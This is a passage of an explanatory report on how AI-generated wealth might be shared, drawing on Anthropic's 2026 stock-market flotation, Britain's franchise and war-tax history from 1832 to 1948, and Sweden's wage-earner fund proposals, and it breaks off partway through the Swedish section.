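# When AI Wealth Gets Shared: Evidence from Welfare States, Oil Funds and Current Proposals

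## The wealth at stake and what might cause it to be shared

Artificial intelligence has made a few companies and their owners extremely rich. Governments can tax the gains, companies can give some of them away, or the public can own a stake from the outset. Societies have argued before about who should share in new wealth, including industrial fortunes in Britain and oil in Norway, Alaska and the Gulf. Some governments spent the new income on pensions, health care or yearly cheques, while others kept most of it for a ruling circle.

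The sums at stake in AI became much easier to see in November 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, became the first major AI developer to sell shares on a stock exchange. To do so, it had to publish its accounts and name its main owners.

### Rent and windfall

In economics, rent is income beyond what is needed to keep an asset or a firm in use. It usually arises because the asset is scarce or something protects the firm from competition. A windfall is a very large gain that was not needed to persuade its owners to invest. The two overlap but are not the same.

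Suppose an investor puts $100 million into an AI start-up that has a one in ten chance of succeeding. She will lose everything if it fails, so she wants at least $1 billion if it succeeds. It succeeds, and over its life the company takes in $5 billion more than it spends on staff, electricity and everything else it needs to stay open. All $5 billion is rent, since the company would keep running without it. Only $4 billion is windfall, because she would not have invested without the prospect of the first $1 billion.

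The difference matters for taxation. A tax on part of the $4 billion would not have changed her decision, even if she had known about it from the start. A tax on the whole $5 billion would not close the company either, but it would discourage the next investor from investing. Owners therefore have a reason to insist that success was unlikely and the necessary reward high, and outsiders can rarely check the odds afterwards. Rent can also disappear without any tax. If a rival brings out an equally good product, prices fall and the gain goes to customers.

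### Sharing before and after the money arrives

Redistribution moves income or wealth after someone has earned it, through taxes, transfers or public services. In the example, the government taxes the windfall and spends the money on schools. Predistribution arranges ownership, skills or bargaining power so that income spreads more evenly in the first place. In the example, the staff or a public fund would own 30% of the start-up from its first day and receive 30% of its earnings. An advance commitment is a binding promise to share gains, made before anyone knows who will receive them. For instance, ten start-ups, of which perhaps one will succeed, might all sign a contract to hand over half of any windfall. The term describes when the promise is made, so it can involve either kind of sharing. The ten could promise cash later or issue shares now.

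In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue for acting early, because payments after the fact do not change the forces that keep producing inequality. They would rather widen ownership of AI companies, pool computing power across countries and support applications that extend what workers can do. They accept that this might slow growth for a time, and that redistribution may still be necessary. Early ownership is also difficult in practice because a public fund cannot tell which start-ups will succeed. If only one of ten does, a fund that buys into just one has a nine in ten chance of ending up with nothing, so it has to buy into all ten.

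### How large the fortunes are and who holds them

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November. That price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but $1.27 trillion according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). Both figures can be right because they imply different share counts, about 18 billion and 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that do not exist yet. Employees hold options to buy shares later at a low fixed price, and Amazon holds loans to Anthropic that it can convert into stock, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). These would account for most of the gap. By 3 December the price had reached $122.14,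 which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), or about $1.6 trillion using the smaller share count.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not yet gone public, so its valuation rests on a price that a few investors accepted in private. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts it at $1.25 trillion as of early November and reports plans to go public in 2027. This figure deserves more caution than Anthropic's because OpenAI had first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and in early December it was still trying to fill a reduced round of $20 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

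Anthropic's largest outside owners are Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company at the flotation, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg calculates that the two had invested roughly $51 billion, which leaves a paper gain of some $260 billion. Anthropic's seven founders own shares worth about $20 billion each, or $142 billion together (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Cameron puts employees' options and shares at more than $270 billion at the first day's close, in a company with about 5,300 staff.

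Ownership and control are separate at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to income. Amazon and Google, as strategic partners, hold non-voting stock. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Any decision within the company to share its wealth would therefore fall largely to the founders, who have made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their stock, and to the directors the trust elects.

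Amazon also invested $50 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, while the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank invested $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). At the price they paid, the three bought about 13% of the company. Nvidia then committed $10 billion to a private sale of Anthropic stock alongside the flotation, and the chip makers AMD, Broadcom and Micron joined the same sale, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Chip makers therefore own shares in companies that buy their chips.

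Ordinary people hold AI wealth mostly indirectly, through pension and index funds that own shares in listed companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their direct access to Anthropic is narrower. Anthropic put 1.127 billion shares on the market (Anthropic, 2026), about 8.5% of those in issue, and pension funds had to compete for them with every other buyer. A worker whose employer has promised a fixed pension gains nothing when the fund does well, and people without savings hold nothing at all. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

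Wages matter more to most households than shares do, and the same three economists are pessimistic about wages. They model an economy that combines machines, human thinking and AI. While AI is a tool that somebody has to operate, adding more of it makes human work more valuable. Once AI can carry out every essential task alone, it replaces people, and because the supply of AI grows faster than the supply of workers, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) falls. Income shifts to owners, and eventually mainly to the owners of chips and robots, the inputs that grow most slowly. These results depend on assumptions about technology that may not come true. Growiec and colleagues themselves say AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding.

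### Market value and realised profit

A market value of $1.5 trillion reflects expected future profits. For investors to earn a return of 5% a year on that sum, the company must eventually earn $75 billion a year. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and the cost of paying staff in stock, the business made a profit, but far less than it would need to justify its share price.

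For now, much of the cash goes to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Lichtenberg finds that at least $121 billion of that will go to Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Some of the gain also goes to customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If rivals keep undercutting one another, the rent in AI may be smaller than the valuations imply, or it may go to the owners of chips and data centres rather than the companies that build the models.

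The gap between paper wealth and cash also affects what a government can tax. Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of stock when the company went public and kept about $20 billion. Income taxes generally apply to a gain only when the owner sells, so an ordinary income tax would apply to the $280 million but not to the $20 billion until the founder sold it, which may never happen. The founders also couldn't sell all their remaining stock at the quoted price, because selling so much at once would push the price down.

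### The commitment problem

Owners who have not yet earned the profits could promise a share now, but they may have little reason to keep the promise once the money arrives. For example, the start-up described earlier might need a town's permission to build a data centre and offer residents half of any windfall, which would be $2 billion. Once the data centre is running and the money has come in, the company no longer needs the permission and has $4 billion with which to defend itself. It would come out far ahead by spending $200 million on lawyers and lobbyists if that let it avoid paying the $2 billion.

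Residents who think ahead can foresee step two, so they do not believe the offer. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to convince because the person making it will later have the power and the motive to break it. CIP warns of the same problem with AI companies, whose owners might become wealthy enough to overturn, evade or ignore a legal promise to share. Governments have this difficulty with investors, since a minister can promise low taxes and then raise them once the data centres are built.

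Each remedy gives the weaker side something at step one that the stronger side cannot easily take back, such as shares with votes attached or a contract that an independent court will enforce. But companies can issue new shares until the old ones are a small fraction of the total, and a parliament can repeal laws an earlier one passed.

### Five conditions that might bring sharing about

Owners and governments have nonetheless shared large fortunes, and kept doing so for decades. Five conditions might explain when they do, and each is a hypothesis that historical evidence can count against.

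1. The beneficiaries can outvote or threaten the owners. The threat may be a lost election, a strike or a revolt. Since people with few shares outnumber people with many, voting alone ought to produce a good deal of sharing. The obvious objection is that wealthy people also influence which proposals ever come to a vote.

2. The state depends on the beneficiaries for taxes, work or soldiers. A government that needs its people has to bargain with them, and so does an employer. CIP expects AI to weaken this condition, because owners who can profit without a large workforce have less reason to compromise with it.

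3. The wealth cannot easily leave. An oil field stays where it is, while a company can move its headquarters. AI falls somewhere between the two. A model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another country, but the data centres and power lines that run it stay put. Immobile wealth is also easier for a ruler to seize and keep, so this condition may explain how a state gets hold of money without explaining why it passes the money on.

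4. The rule exists before the money arrives. At that stage nobody knows for certain who will pay, and nobody has a fortune to spend on resisting. Whether it is already too late for AI depends on which money one means, as the shareholders' gains have arrived and most of the profits have not.

5. Many people receive something visible that they will defend. Millions of voters will notice if a yearly payment stops. Few will notice if the government stops using the same sum to pay down its debt. This condition concerns whether a rule survives more than whether anyone adopts it.

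Rich democracies often meet several of these conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused wealth to be shared. Cases where only one condition held are more informative.

One prediction is that rich democracies will share AI wealth as they have shared earlier wealth, because voters outnumber owners and already have tax offices, courts and pension systems they can use to claim a share. The opposing prediction is that rulers and owners will no longer need the public, because machines will do the work and the income from them will fund the state, much as oil income does in a petrostate.

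## Britain from 1832 to 1948: votes, unions and war taxes

In 1830 landowners and a newer class of factory, mine and shipping owners held most of Britain's wealth, and landowners ran its parliament. A few hundred thousand men could vote for the House of Commons, and the House of Lords, whose members mostly inherited their seats, could block any law. Parliament had dropped the income tax after the Napoleonic Wars and relied heavily on taxes on goods, which took a larger share of a labourer's income than of a landlord's. By 1948 Parliament taxed the largest incomes at more than 90% and paid for pensions, unemployment benefit and a free health service.

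This happened without a revolution, so Britain is a good place to test whether owners share when the public can outvote or threaten them. But Britain widened the vote, built mass trade unions and fought two world wars within a few decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Four extensions of the vote

The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year in rent. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote, according to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000). *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) traces the Act's fifteen-month passage through Parliament. The Commons passed the first version by 302 votes to 301. The Lords rejected a later version in October 1831, and riots followed. The Lords gave way in June 1832, after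 the king had agreed to appoint enough new members to outvote them.

A second act, in 1867, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. A third act, in 1884, roughly doubled the electorate. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, raising the electorate to about 21 million. Women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

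### Why owners might give votes away

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the property owners in parliament feared a revolution, so they gave votes to people who could then tax them. In their account, a promise of future payments would not have prevented a revolution because of the commitment problem, meaning that the owners would stop paying once the crowds went home. Votes were a more credible offer because they are harder to take back.

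Their model makes the argument precise. Let λ be the share of the population who are poor, H the average income and h what a poor person earns. In some years the poor are organised well enough to overthrow the rich. The fighting destroys part of the economy and leaves a fraction μ of it, which the poor divide among themselves. Each of them then gets μH/λ a year, so they prefer a revolution to the status quo when

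μH/λ > h

The revolution constraint is that the rich must keep the poor at least as well off as a revolution would make them. Suppose 80 people earn £50 a year each and 20 people earn £300, for an average of £100. If 60% of the economy survives a revolution and the poor divide it among themselves, each gets 0.6 × £100 / 0.8 = £75 a year. That is more than £50, so the rich have to act to prevent a revolution.

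The rich could tax all income at 60%, the highest rate the state can collect in this example before people move their income out of its reach, and share the proceeds equally. A poor person would keep £20 of her earnings and receive £60, for a total of £80. But the rich will do this only while the threat lasts. Suppose a threat arises in one year out of ten, and people value each year's income at 10% less than the previous year's.

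| What the rich do | A poor person's income | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the poor revolt | £75 every year | £750 |
| Pay only in years of threat | £80 this year, then usually £50 | £557 |
| Extend the vote | £80 every year | £800 |

The poor turn down the payments and accept the vote. Each rich person is left with £180 a year, far less than £300, but a revolution would leave them with nothing.

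If the threat arises in nine years out of ten, occasional payments are worth £773, and the poor accept them. Such a frequent threat makes the rich's promise to pay believable, so they can keep political power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its parliament still could not appoint ministers.

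Acemoglu and Robinson's 2018 correction to *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* revised the proposition that separates the two outcomes, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds to that revision. When threats are fairly common, the poor may accept one year's payment because they expect to win the vote at the next threat, which lets the rich put off reform. In the example, this happens when threats arise in roughly 31% to 81% of years. If they arise in only one year in ten, the poor still refuse, because a payment now and the vote later are together worth only £672.

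### How well the threat explains 1832 and 1867

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 act, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne checked the parliamentary record and found that Grey said almost exactly this in November 1830, months before the government introduced a bill. From the context, Osborne concludes that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including votes for all men. Grey opposed such a change and hoped a modest reform would make it unnecessary.

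The act also fits the model badly. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving votes to a minority of the poor has no value as a commitment, since that minority can't set the tax rate, and the 1832 act left most working men without the vote. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) studies how members of the Commons voted on 22 March 1831 and finds that violent unrest had some influence in towns but none in the countryside. Peaceful campaigning also mattered, as did self-interest among members whose counties stood to gain seats.

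Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that the Whigs, the party behind the act, had a different motive. They wanted to limit the Crown, which used pensions, paid posts and government contracts to buy the loyalty of members of parliament. In 1831 they put the cost of civil government under parliamentary control. The next year they abolished "rotten boroughs", seats with so few voters that one patron could own them, and took the vote from poor men who lived outside the towns where they voted. The electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs. Elected town councils followed in 1835. Taxpayers now trusted the state with more money, which went to police. In 81 towns that set up forces in 1836, policing took an average of 23% of the following year's budget.

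*Inequality and Democratization* (2014), by the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels, gives a similar account. It argues that pressure for democracy usually comes from a rising middle class that has new wealth but no political power and fears that the existing rulers will tax or seize what it has, and that the poor and their demands for redistribution matter much less. On this reading, the vote began as protection for new fortunes, and there was no reason to expect it to lead to pensions.

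The threat of revolution as an explanation fits 1867 better. A sharp recession had caused hardship, the Reform League was campaigning for the vote, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The act that followed gave working men significant electoral weight, but little redistribution followed for four decades.

### What the voter in the middle wants

The standard reason to expect redistribution from a wider franchise comes from a 1981 paper by the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, restate it simply. The government taxes all income at the same rate τ and pays everyone an equal share of the proceeds. A person who earns y, in a country where the average is ȳ, ends up with

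(1 − τ)y + τȳ − C(τ)ȳ

where C(τ) is the fraction of income lost because taxes distort what people do. Anyone who earns more than the average wants no tax at all. Anyone below the average wants a tax, and the poorer they are, the higher they want it. If everyone votes on the rate, the voter in the middle of the income ranking gets her way.

Suppose five people earn £20, £40, £60, £80 and £300, an average of £100, and a tax rate of τ causes a loss of τ²/2 of average income. If only the richest can vote, the tax is zero. If the richest three can vote, the middle voter earns £80 and chooses 20%. If all five can vote, the middle voter earns £60 and chooses 40%, which raises the poorest person's income from £20 to £44. Each extension of the vote makes the deciding voter someone with a lower income, who chooses a higher tax.

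British taxes did not follow this path. Parliament brought back the income tax in 1842 at a single rate of almost 3%, and the rate stayed between just under 1% and just under 5% for the rest of the century, according to *Taxing the rich by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage*, a newspaper extract from their book. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of the book, reports their finding that none of the Reform Acts led to higher top rates in the years that followed.

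Acemoglu and Robinson point out that total taxes rose from 8.12% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927, but the First World War fell between those dates. They also cite a fall in the Gini coefficient for England and Wales from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Most of that fall must have had causes other than redistribution, since the income tax was still tiny in 1901 and the state paid no pensions. Acemoglu and Robinson credit part of it to a growing number of skilled workers. The economic historian Charles Feinstein has also disputed the figures.

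Several things could explain the delay. Many working men still lacked the vote before 1918, because the rules required a settled home. Elections also turned on Ireland, religion and trade, while the model has only one issue. And the Lords could reject whatever the Commons voted for.

### Pensions and the People's Budget

Redistribution on a noticeable scale began under the Liberals, who won the 1906 election with the help of a pact with the new Labour Party. In 1907 the chancellor, Herbert Asquith, began to tax earnings at a lower rate than investment income, according to The Independent's *The Timeline*. A 1908 act created pensions of up to five shillings a week for people over 70 with low incomes, funded by general taxation rather than contributions.

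Asquith's successor as Chancellor, David Lloyd George, needed money for the pensions and for new battleships. His 1909 "People's Budget" raised income tax and death duties, added a "super-tax" on incomes above £5,000 and taxed increases in the value of land. The Lords broke with custom and rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75.

Two general elections followed in 1910. The Liberals lost their majority but stayed in office with the support of Irish and Labour members, and the Lords passed the budget after the first election. The government then moved to limit the Lords' veto. The king agreed to appoint hundreds of new lords if necessary, as William IV had in 1832, and the Lords accepted the Parliament Act of 1911 to avoid being outnumbered. They could then delay a money bill by only a month and most other bills by about two years.

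That act probably mattered more than any tax rate in the budget. The land taxes raised little, and Parliament repealed them in 1920, but landowners never regained the power to block a tax.

The National Insurance Act, also passed in 1911, spread the cost more widely. For health cover, a male worker paid fourpence a week, his employer threepence and the state twopence. A separate scheme insured about 2.25 million workers in trades such as shipbuilding and construction against unemployment. Workers paid much of the cost, so the insurance was partly a way for them to share risk with one another. The economist Ian Gough estimates that all social spending, including education and housing, came to about 4% of national product in 1910.

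The period from 1908 to 1911 is the best evidence that votes and party competition can bring about sharing, because Britain was not then fighting a mass war. But it also suggests that votes achieved little on their own. In 1913, taxes of all kinds took 5.4% of a £100 income and 8.4% of a £50,000 income, according to figures from a wartime study reproduced in *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015).

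### What the wars changed

The same study gives the total tax burden in later years.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

Between 1913 and 1918, the tax burden roughly doubled for the poorest group and rose sixfold for the richest. The top rate of income tax rose from 17.2% in 1915 to 60% in 1920 and 1921, and the top rate of inheritance tax reached 40%.

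Scheve and Stasavage attribute the difference to what people thought was fair. In peacetime, they argue, supporters of taxing the rich say that the rich can afford it, opponents reply that everyone should pay the same rate, and neither side persuades the other. Conscription, which Britain introduced in January 1916, gave supporters a stronger argument. They could say that the state was taking young men's lives while owners of capital stayed at home and profited from war orders, and that a heavy tax on wealth would compensate for this. Campaigners called this the "conscription of wealth". Scheve and Stasavage classified speeches about income tax in the British parliament and found that arguments of this kind rose from less than 6% of fairness claims before the war to 62% during it.

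Scheve and Stasavage also compared countries. According to Hemel's review, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War, but only from 10% to 17% in those that did not. The 63% figure looks too high, because the chart of the same comparison in their own slides stops at 50%, but the gap is large either way.

A longer comparison covers 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. It compares each country's top rate after a mass war with that country's usual rate, and adjusts for trends common to all countries. A mass war raised the top rate by about 17 percentage points, or about 15 after accounting for the previous rate. Votes for all men had no clear effect. Left-wing governments added between 2 and 4 points. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, who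 reached a similar conclusion. She counted a war as mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served.

These results do not quite rule out a role for democracy. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's estimates, war raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In another, the difference was only about 6 points and could have been due to chance. Voters may have used elections to make governments tax the rich once war had provided a reason to do so.

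Hemel, a law professor, doubts that fairness explains why wars raised taxes on the rich. If young men risk their lives, fairness would justify higher taxes on everybody at home, including people of modest means. He thinks bargaining power is a better explanation. Armies of the railway age needed enormous numbers of men, and most of the available men were not rich, so they could demand a lot in return for service the state could not get elsewhere. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that war gives the rich a reason to resist higher taxes, because they expect to lose property in the fighting. In their study of up to 18 countries, mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

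If Hemel is right, AI could weaken the public's bargaining power, as CIP expects. But neither account explains why tax rates stayed high in peacetime. In Britain, taxes took 42.5% of a £10,000 income in 1918 and still took 39.1% in 1937. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman suggested in 1961 that war gets people used to taxes they would once have refused, and that governments then find other uses for the money.

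### Taxing war profits

The excess profits duty of 1915 came close to being a tax on windfalls. According to The Lonsdale Battalion's *The British Empire at War*, a wartime booklet, a firm compared its current profit with its average for two of the three years before the war and paid duty on the difference. TaxWatch's *Wars, taxes, and excess profits* reports that each business could deduct £200 first. A firm that had averaged £10,000 and now made £30,000 would pay duty on £19,800, which came to £11,880 at the 60% rate in force for part of the war.

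The excess profits duty began at 50%, according to the chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, in Hansard (1919), the official record of parliamentary debates. It peaked at 80% in 1917. Chamberlain called it a "rough and ready method of justice" that Parliament had accepted without much difficulty because of the war. Together with a related levy on munitions firms, it raised £220 million in 1917–18, against a forecast of £200 million (Hansard, *Excess Profits Duty Yield*). Billings and Oats (2014) list many criticisms of the duty but judge it surprisingly successful at raising money and coping with wartime uncertainty.

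StudyLight's *Excess Profits Duty and Tax*, an old encyclopaedia entry, describes the munitions levy as part of a deal between capital, labour and the state to increase production. Owners agreed to hand over profits above a set standard, and unions suspended strikes and rules that protected skilled jobs. The government urgently needed shells, but it could not ask workers for these concessions while their employers grew rich from them.

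Parliament ended the duty in 1921 and introduced a new version in 1939. The rate rose to 100% in 1940. A tax of 100% leaves a firm no reason to control its costs, because every pound it saves goes to the state. The government later promised to refund a fifth of the money after the war, partly to restore some incentive.

Both taxes needed a normal year for comparison. For firms without a pre-war record, the law allowed a set percentage return on capital instead. A government that wanted to tax AI windfalls would probably need a similar rule, because the companies earning them either did not exist a few years ago or were making losses.

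### The welfare state after 1945

William Beveridge, a civil servant turned academic, proposed a single system of social insurance in a 1942 report to the wartime coalition. Labour won its first parliamentary majority in July 1945 and built most of that system. Acts of 1946 created comprehensive National Insurance and the National Health Service, which opened in July 1948 and treated everyone free of charge. Gough puts social spending at about 10% of national product in 1921, 11% in 1937 and 16% in 1951.

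This is the strongest British case for the "power resources" theory, which the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi and others developed. A worker who bargains alone is easy to replace, but workers gain power when they organise in unions and elect their own party. The theory therefore predicts that welfare states grow with union membership and with such parties' years in office. British unions had about 2 million members in 1900 and about 8 million in both 1920 and 1945. They helped found the Labour Party and provided much of its funding.

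The timing of earlier reforms fits the theory less well, as Labour held only about 30 seats when Parliament passed the pensions act. Perhaps the Liberals were trying to keep working-class voters from leaving them, in which case Labour had more influence than its few seats gave it. Scheve and Stasavage's evidence also fits poorly. Their earlier article, *The Conscription of Wealth*, finds that without war, neither universal suffrage nor control by left-wing parties is associated with large increases in tax progressivity.

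But tax rates show who pays, and the power resources theory is mostly about what the state provides. A government can fund a generous welfare state with fairly flat taxes if everybody pays them. In their own figures, war also raised top rates more under left-wing governments, by about 17 extra points in one estimate and 12 in a less certain one. The most plausible reading of Britain is that the wars produced the revenue and a union-backed party decided how to spend it afterwards. Conservative governments kept the health service and the insurance system after 1951.

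### Countries that became democracies after 1960

Britain is one country, and its reforms came so close together that their effects cannot be separated. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson collected data on 184 countries between 1960 and 2010, a period with dozens of switches between dictatorship and democracy. They compared the change in tax revenue and inequality after each switch with the trend in other countries. This removes permanent differences between countries, such as democracies tending to be richer, though they say it does not establish cause.

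Their preferred estimate is that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run. This increase is proportional, so in the simplest version of the calculation, a 15% rise amounts to 2.4 percentage points of national income. The effect builds slowly and peaks about 15 years after the switch to democracy. War had no detectable effect on taxes, but this conflicts less with Britain's experience than it seems to, because few countries in the period fought on the scale of 1914.

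Inequality did not reliably fall. One typical estimate has democracy lowering the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers by 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with a margin of error wide enough to include no change at all. Data on inequality are poor, which may be part of the reason. The economists also suggest three others:

- Rich people who lose their formal power may spend more on lobbying, on control of parties or on local strongmen. Inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few families owned most of the land.
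- Democracy may open professions and businesses to people whom the old regime had shut out. Some of them do much better than others, as happened in South Africa after apartheid.
- The middle class may use its votes to tax both the rich and the poor for its own benefit.

The result for landowners gives some support to the objection that wealthy people can shape which proposals ever come to a vote.

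### Top tax rates after 1980

In Britain the top income tax rate on earnings was 83% in early 1979, and a surcharge took the rate on investment income to 98%. Margaret Thatcher's government cut the top rate on earnings to 60% that year and to 40% in 1988. It has been 45% since 2013. The American top rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, and later governments reversed only part of the cut.

Scheve and Stasavage think top personal tax rates fell because the memory of shared sacrifice faded. They do not think worries about growth explain the cuts, since opponents of high taxes had raised them throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They also do not find that countries cut top personal rates more when they let capital move freely across borders, although other researchers commonly find this for company taxes. Hemel objects that American rates do not fit this timing. The top rate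 stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War and fell to 70% just as the United States sent more troops to Vietnam. In power resources theory, the explanation for Britain is the decline of its unions, whose membership peaked at about 13 million in 1979 and then fell by half. That decline may have helped keep rates low, but it cannot have started the tax cuts, which also began in 1979.

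The benefits survived much better than the tax rates. Millions of voters used the health service and drew the state pension, while very few paid the top rate. Britain also went on taxing particular windfalls. The Open University Business School's *Taxing financial winners from coronavirus to pay for the crisis* compares the 1915 duty with two later taxes. Thatcher's government took about £400 million from banks in 1981, after high interest rates had raised their profits, and the Labour chancellor Gordon Brown took about £5 billion from privatised utilities in 1997. Both were one-off taxes on past profits, and the companies could not easily move their British depositors or water pipes abroad.

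## Sweden's wage-earner funds, 1976 to 1992

British governments taxed the incomes and estates of the rich. In the 1970s Swedish unions asked for company shares as well. Their plan is the closest precedent for a share levy, a tax that a company pays in its own stock. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed such a levy for American AI companies.

Sweden never enacted a share levy, although it looked like a promising place to try one. The Social Democratic Party had led the government for more than 40 years and, with the unions' support, had built a generous system of pensions and health care. Power resources theory would predict success in a country with such a strong labour movement. Parliament created "wage-earner funds" in 1983, but they used tax money to buy shares as any other investor would, and the next centre-right government abolished them.

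### Equal pay and excess profits

From the 1950s, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) tried to win the same pay for the same work at every firm, however profitable. LO economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner designed the policy. The state helped workers who lost their jobs move to stronger firms. According to *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022), employers accepted the arrangement because it reduced competition among them for staff.

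Suppose one firm could afford to pay 120,000 kronor a year for a job and another only 90,000. LO negotiates 100,000 at both. The weaker firm closes and its workers move. The stronger firm keeps an extra 20,000 kronor per worker, or 20 million if it employs 1,000 people. This is rent, and it exists because the workers kept to the rule of equal pay and asked for less than they could have got. But their restraint does nothing for low-paid workers elsewhere, and the money goes to shareholders.

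In *Employee Investment Funds*, Meidner (1978) calls this a dilemma because the better the policy worked, the larger these profits became. Westerberg adds that the profits were smaller in practice than in theory, since firms short of workers often paid more than the national agreement required.

LO's 1971 congress asked for a study of the problem, and Meidner led it with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond. His aims were to support the equal-pay policy, stop wealth from concentrating among existing owners, and give employees more influence over the economy.

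### How the funds would take over

Meidner's team proposed that each year a firm should issue new voting shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit and give them to union-controlled funds. The rule would apply to firms above a threshold of between 50 and 100 employees, which together employed 60% to 70% of workers. The money would stay in the firm, so the levy would not reduce what it could invest.

If a firm has 1 million shares worth 100 kronor each and makes a 10% profit on its capital, it earns 10 million kronor. It keeps 2 million, for which it gives the fund 20,000 new shares, and pays the other 8 million to shareholders. The firm is now worth 102 million kronor and has 1.02 million shares, so the share price is still 100 kronor. If this repeats every year, the number of shares grows by 2% a year, and after n years the original owners hold 1 million shares out of 1 million × 1.02ⁿ. They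 lose their majority when 1.02ⁿ reaches 2, which takes 35 years. If the firm makes 20%, the number of shares grows by 4% a year and the fund gets its majority in 18 years.

| Years | Fund's stake at 10% profit | Fund's stake at 20% profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 32% |
| 20 | 33% | 54% |
| 35 | 50% | 75% |

LO's own projections, reproduced in Ikebe's *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (2022), are slightly slower, with 49% after 35 years at the lower rate and 52% after 20 years at the higher one. A fund might also gain effective control well before it had a majority if nobody else held a large stake. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question* cites a projection that employees would have working control of the carmaker Volvo in five years.

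The original owners' income falls much less than their control of the company. In the example with a 10% profit, they receive 8 kronor a share every year instead of 10, and the figure never drops further. A 20% tax on profits would cost them the same amount, but they would still control the company after 35 years.

Meidner's team insisted on collecting the levy in new shares because owners could block a cash levy by refusing to sell their existing ones. They also ruled out personal accounts, since workers who could sell their shares would gradually return them to private owners. Under the plan, the unions would spend much of the dividends on education, research and culture.

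### From the union congress to the 1983 law

LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976, and the delegates sang the Internationale. According to Meidner, they accepted the plan as a basis for further work and left the details open.

In an October 1975 survey of about 400 business leaders, two thirds expected the Social Democrats to tone the plan down before the next election, while a third feared a catastrophe. The industrialist Marcus Wallenberg called the plan a "half-cooked egg" that clever politicians would not eat. Another industrialist, Erland Waldenström, led a group that proposed tax relief for individual workers who chose to save in shares.

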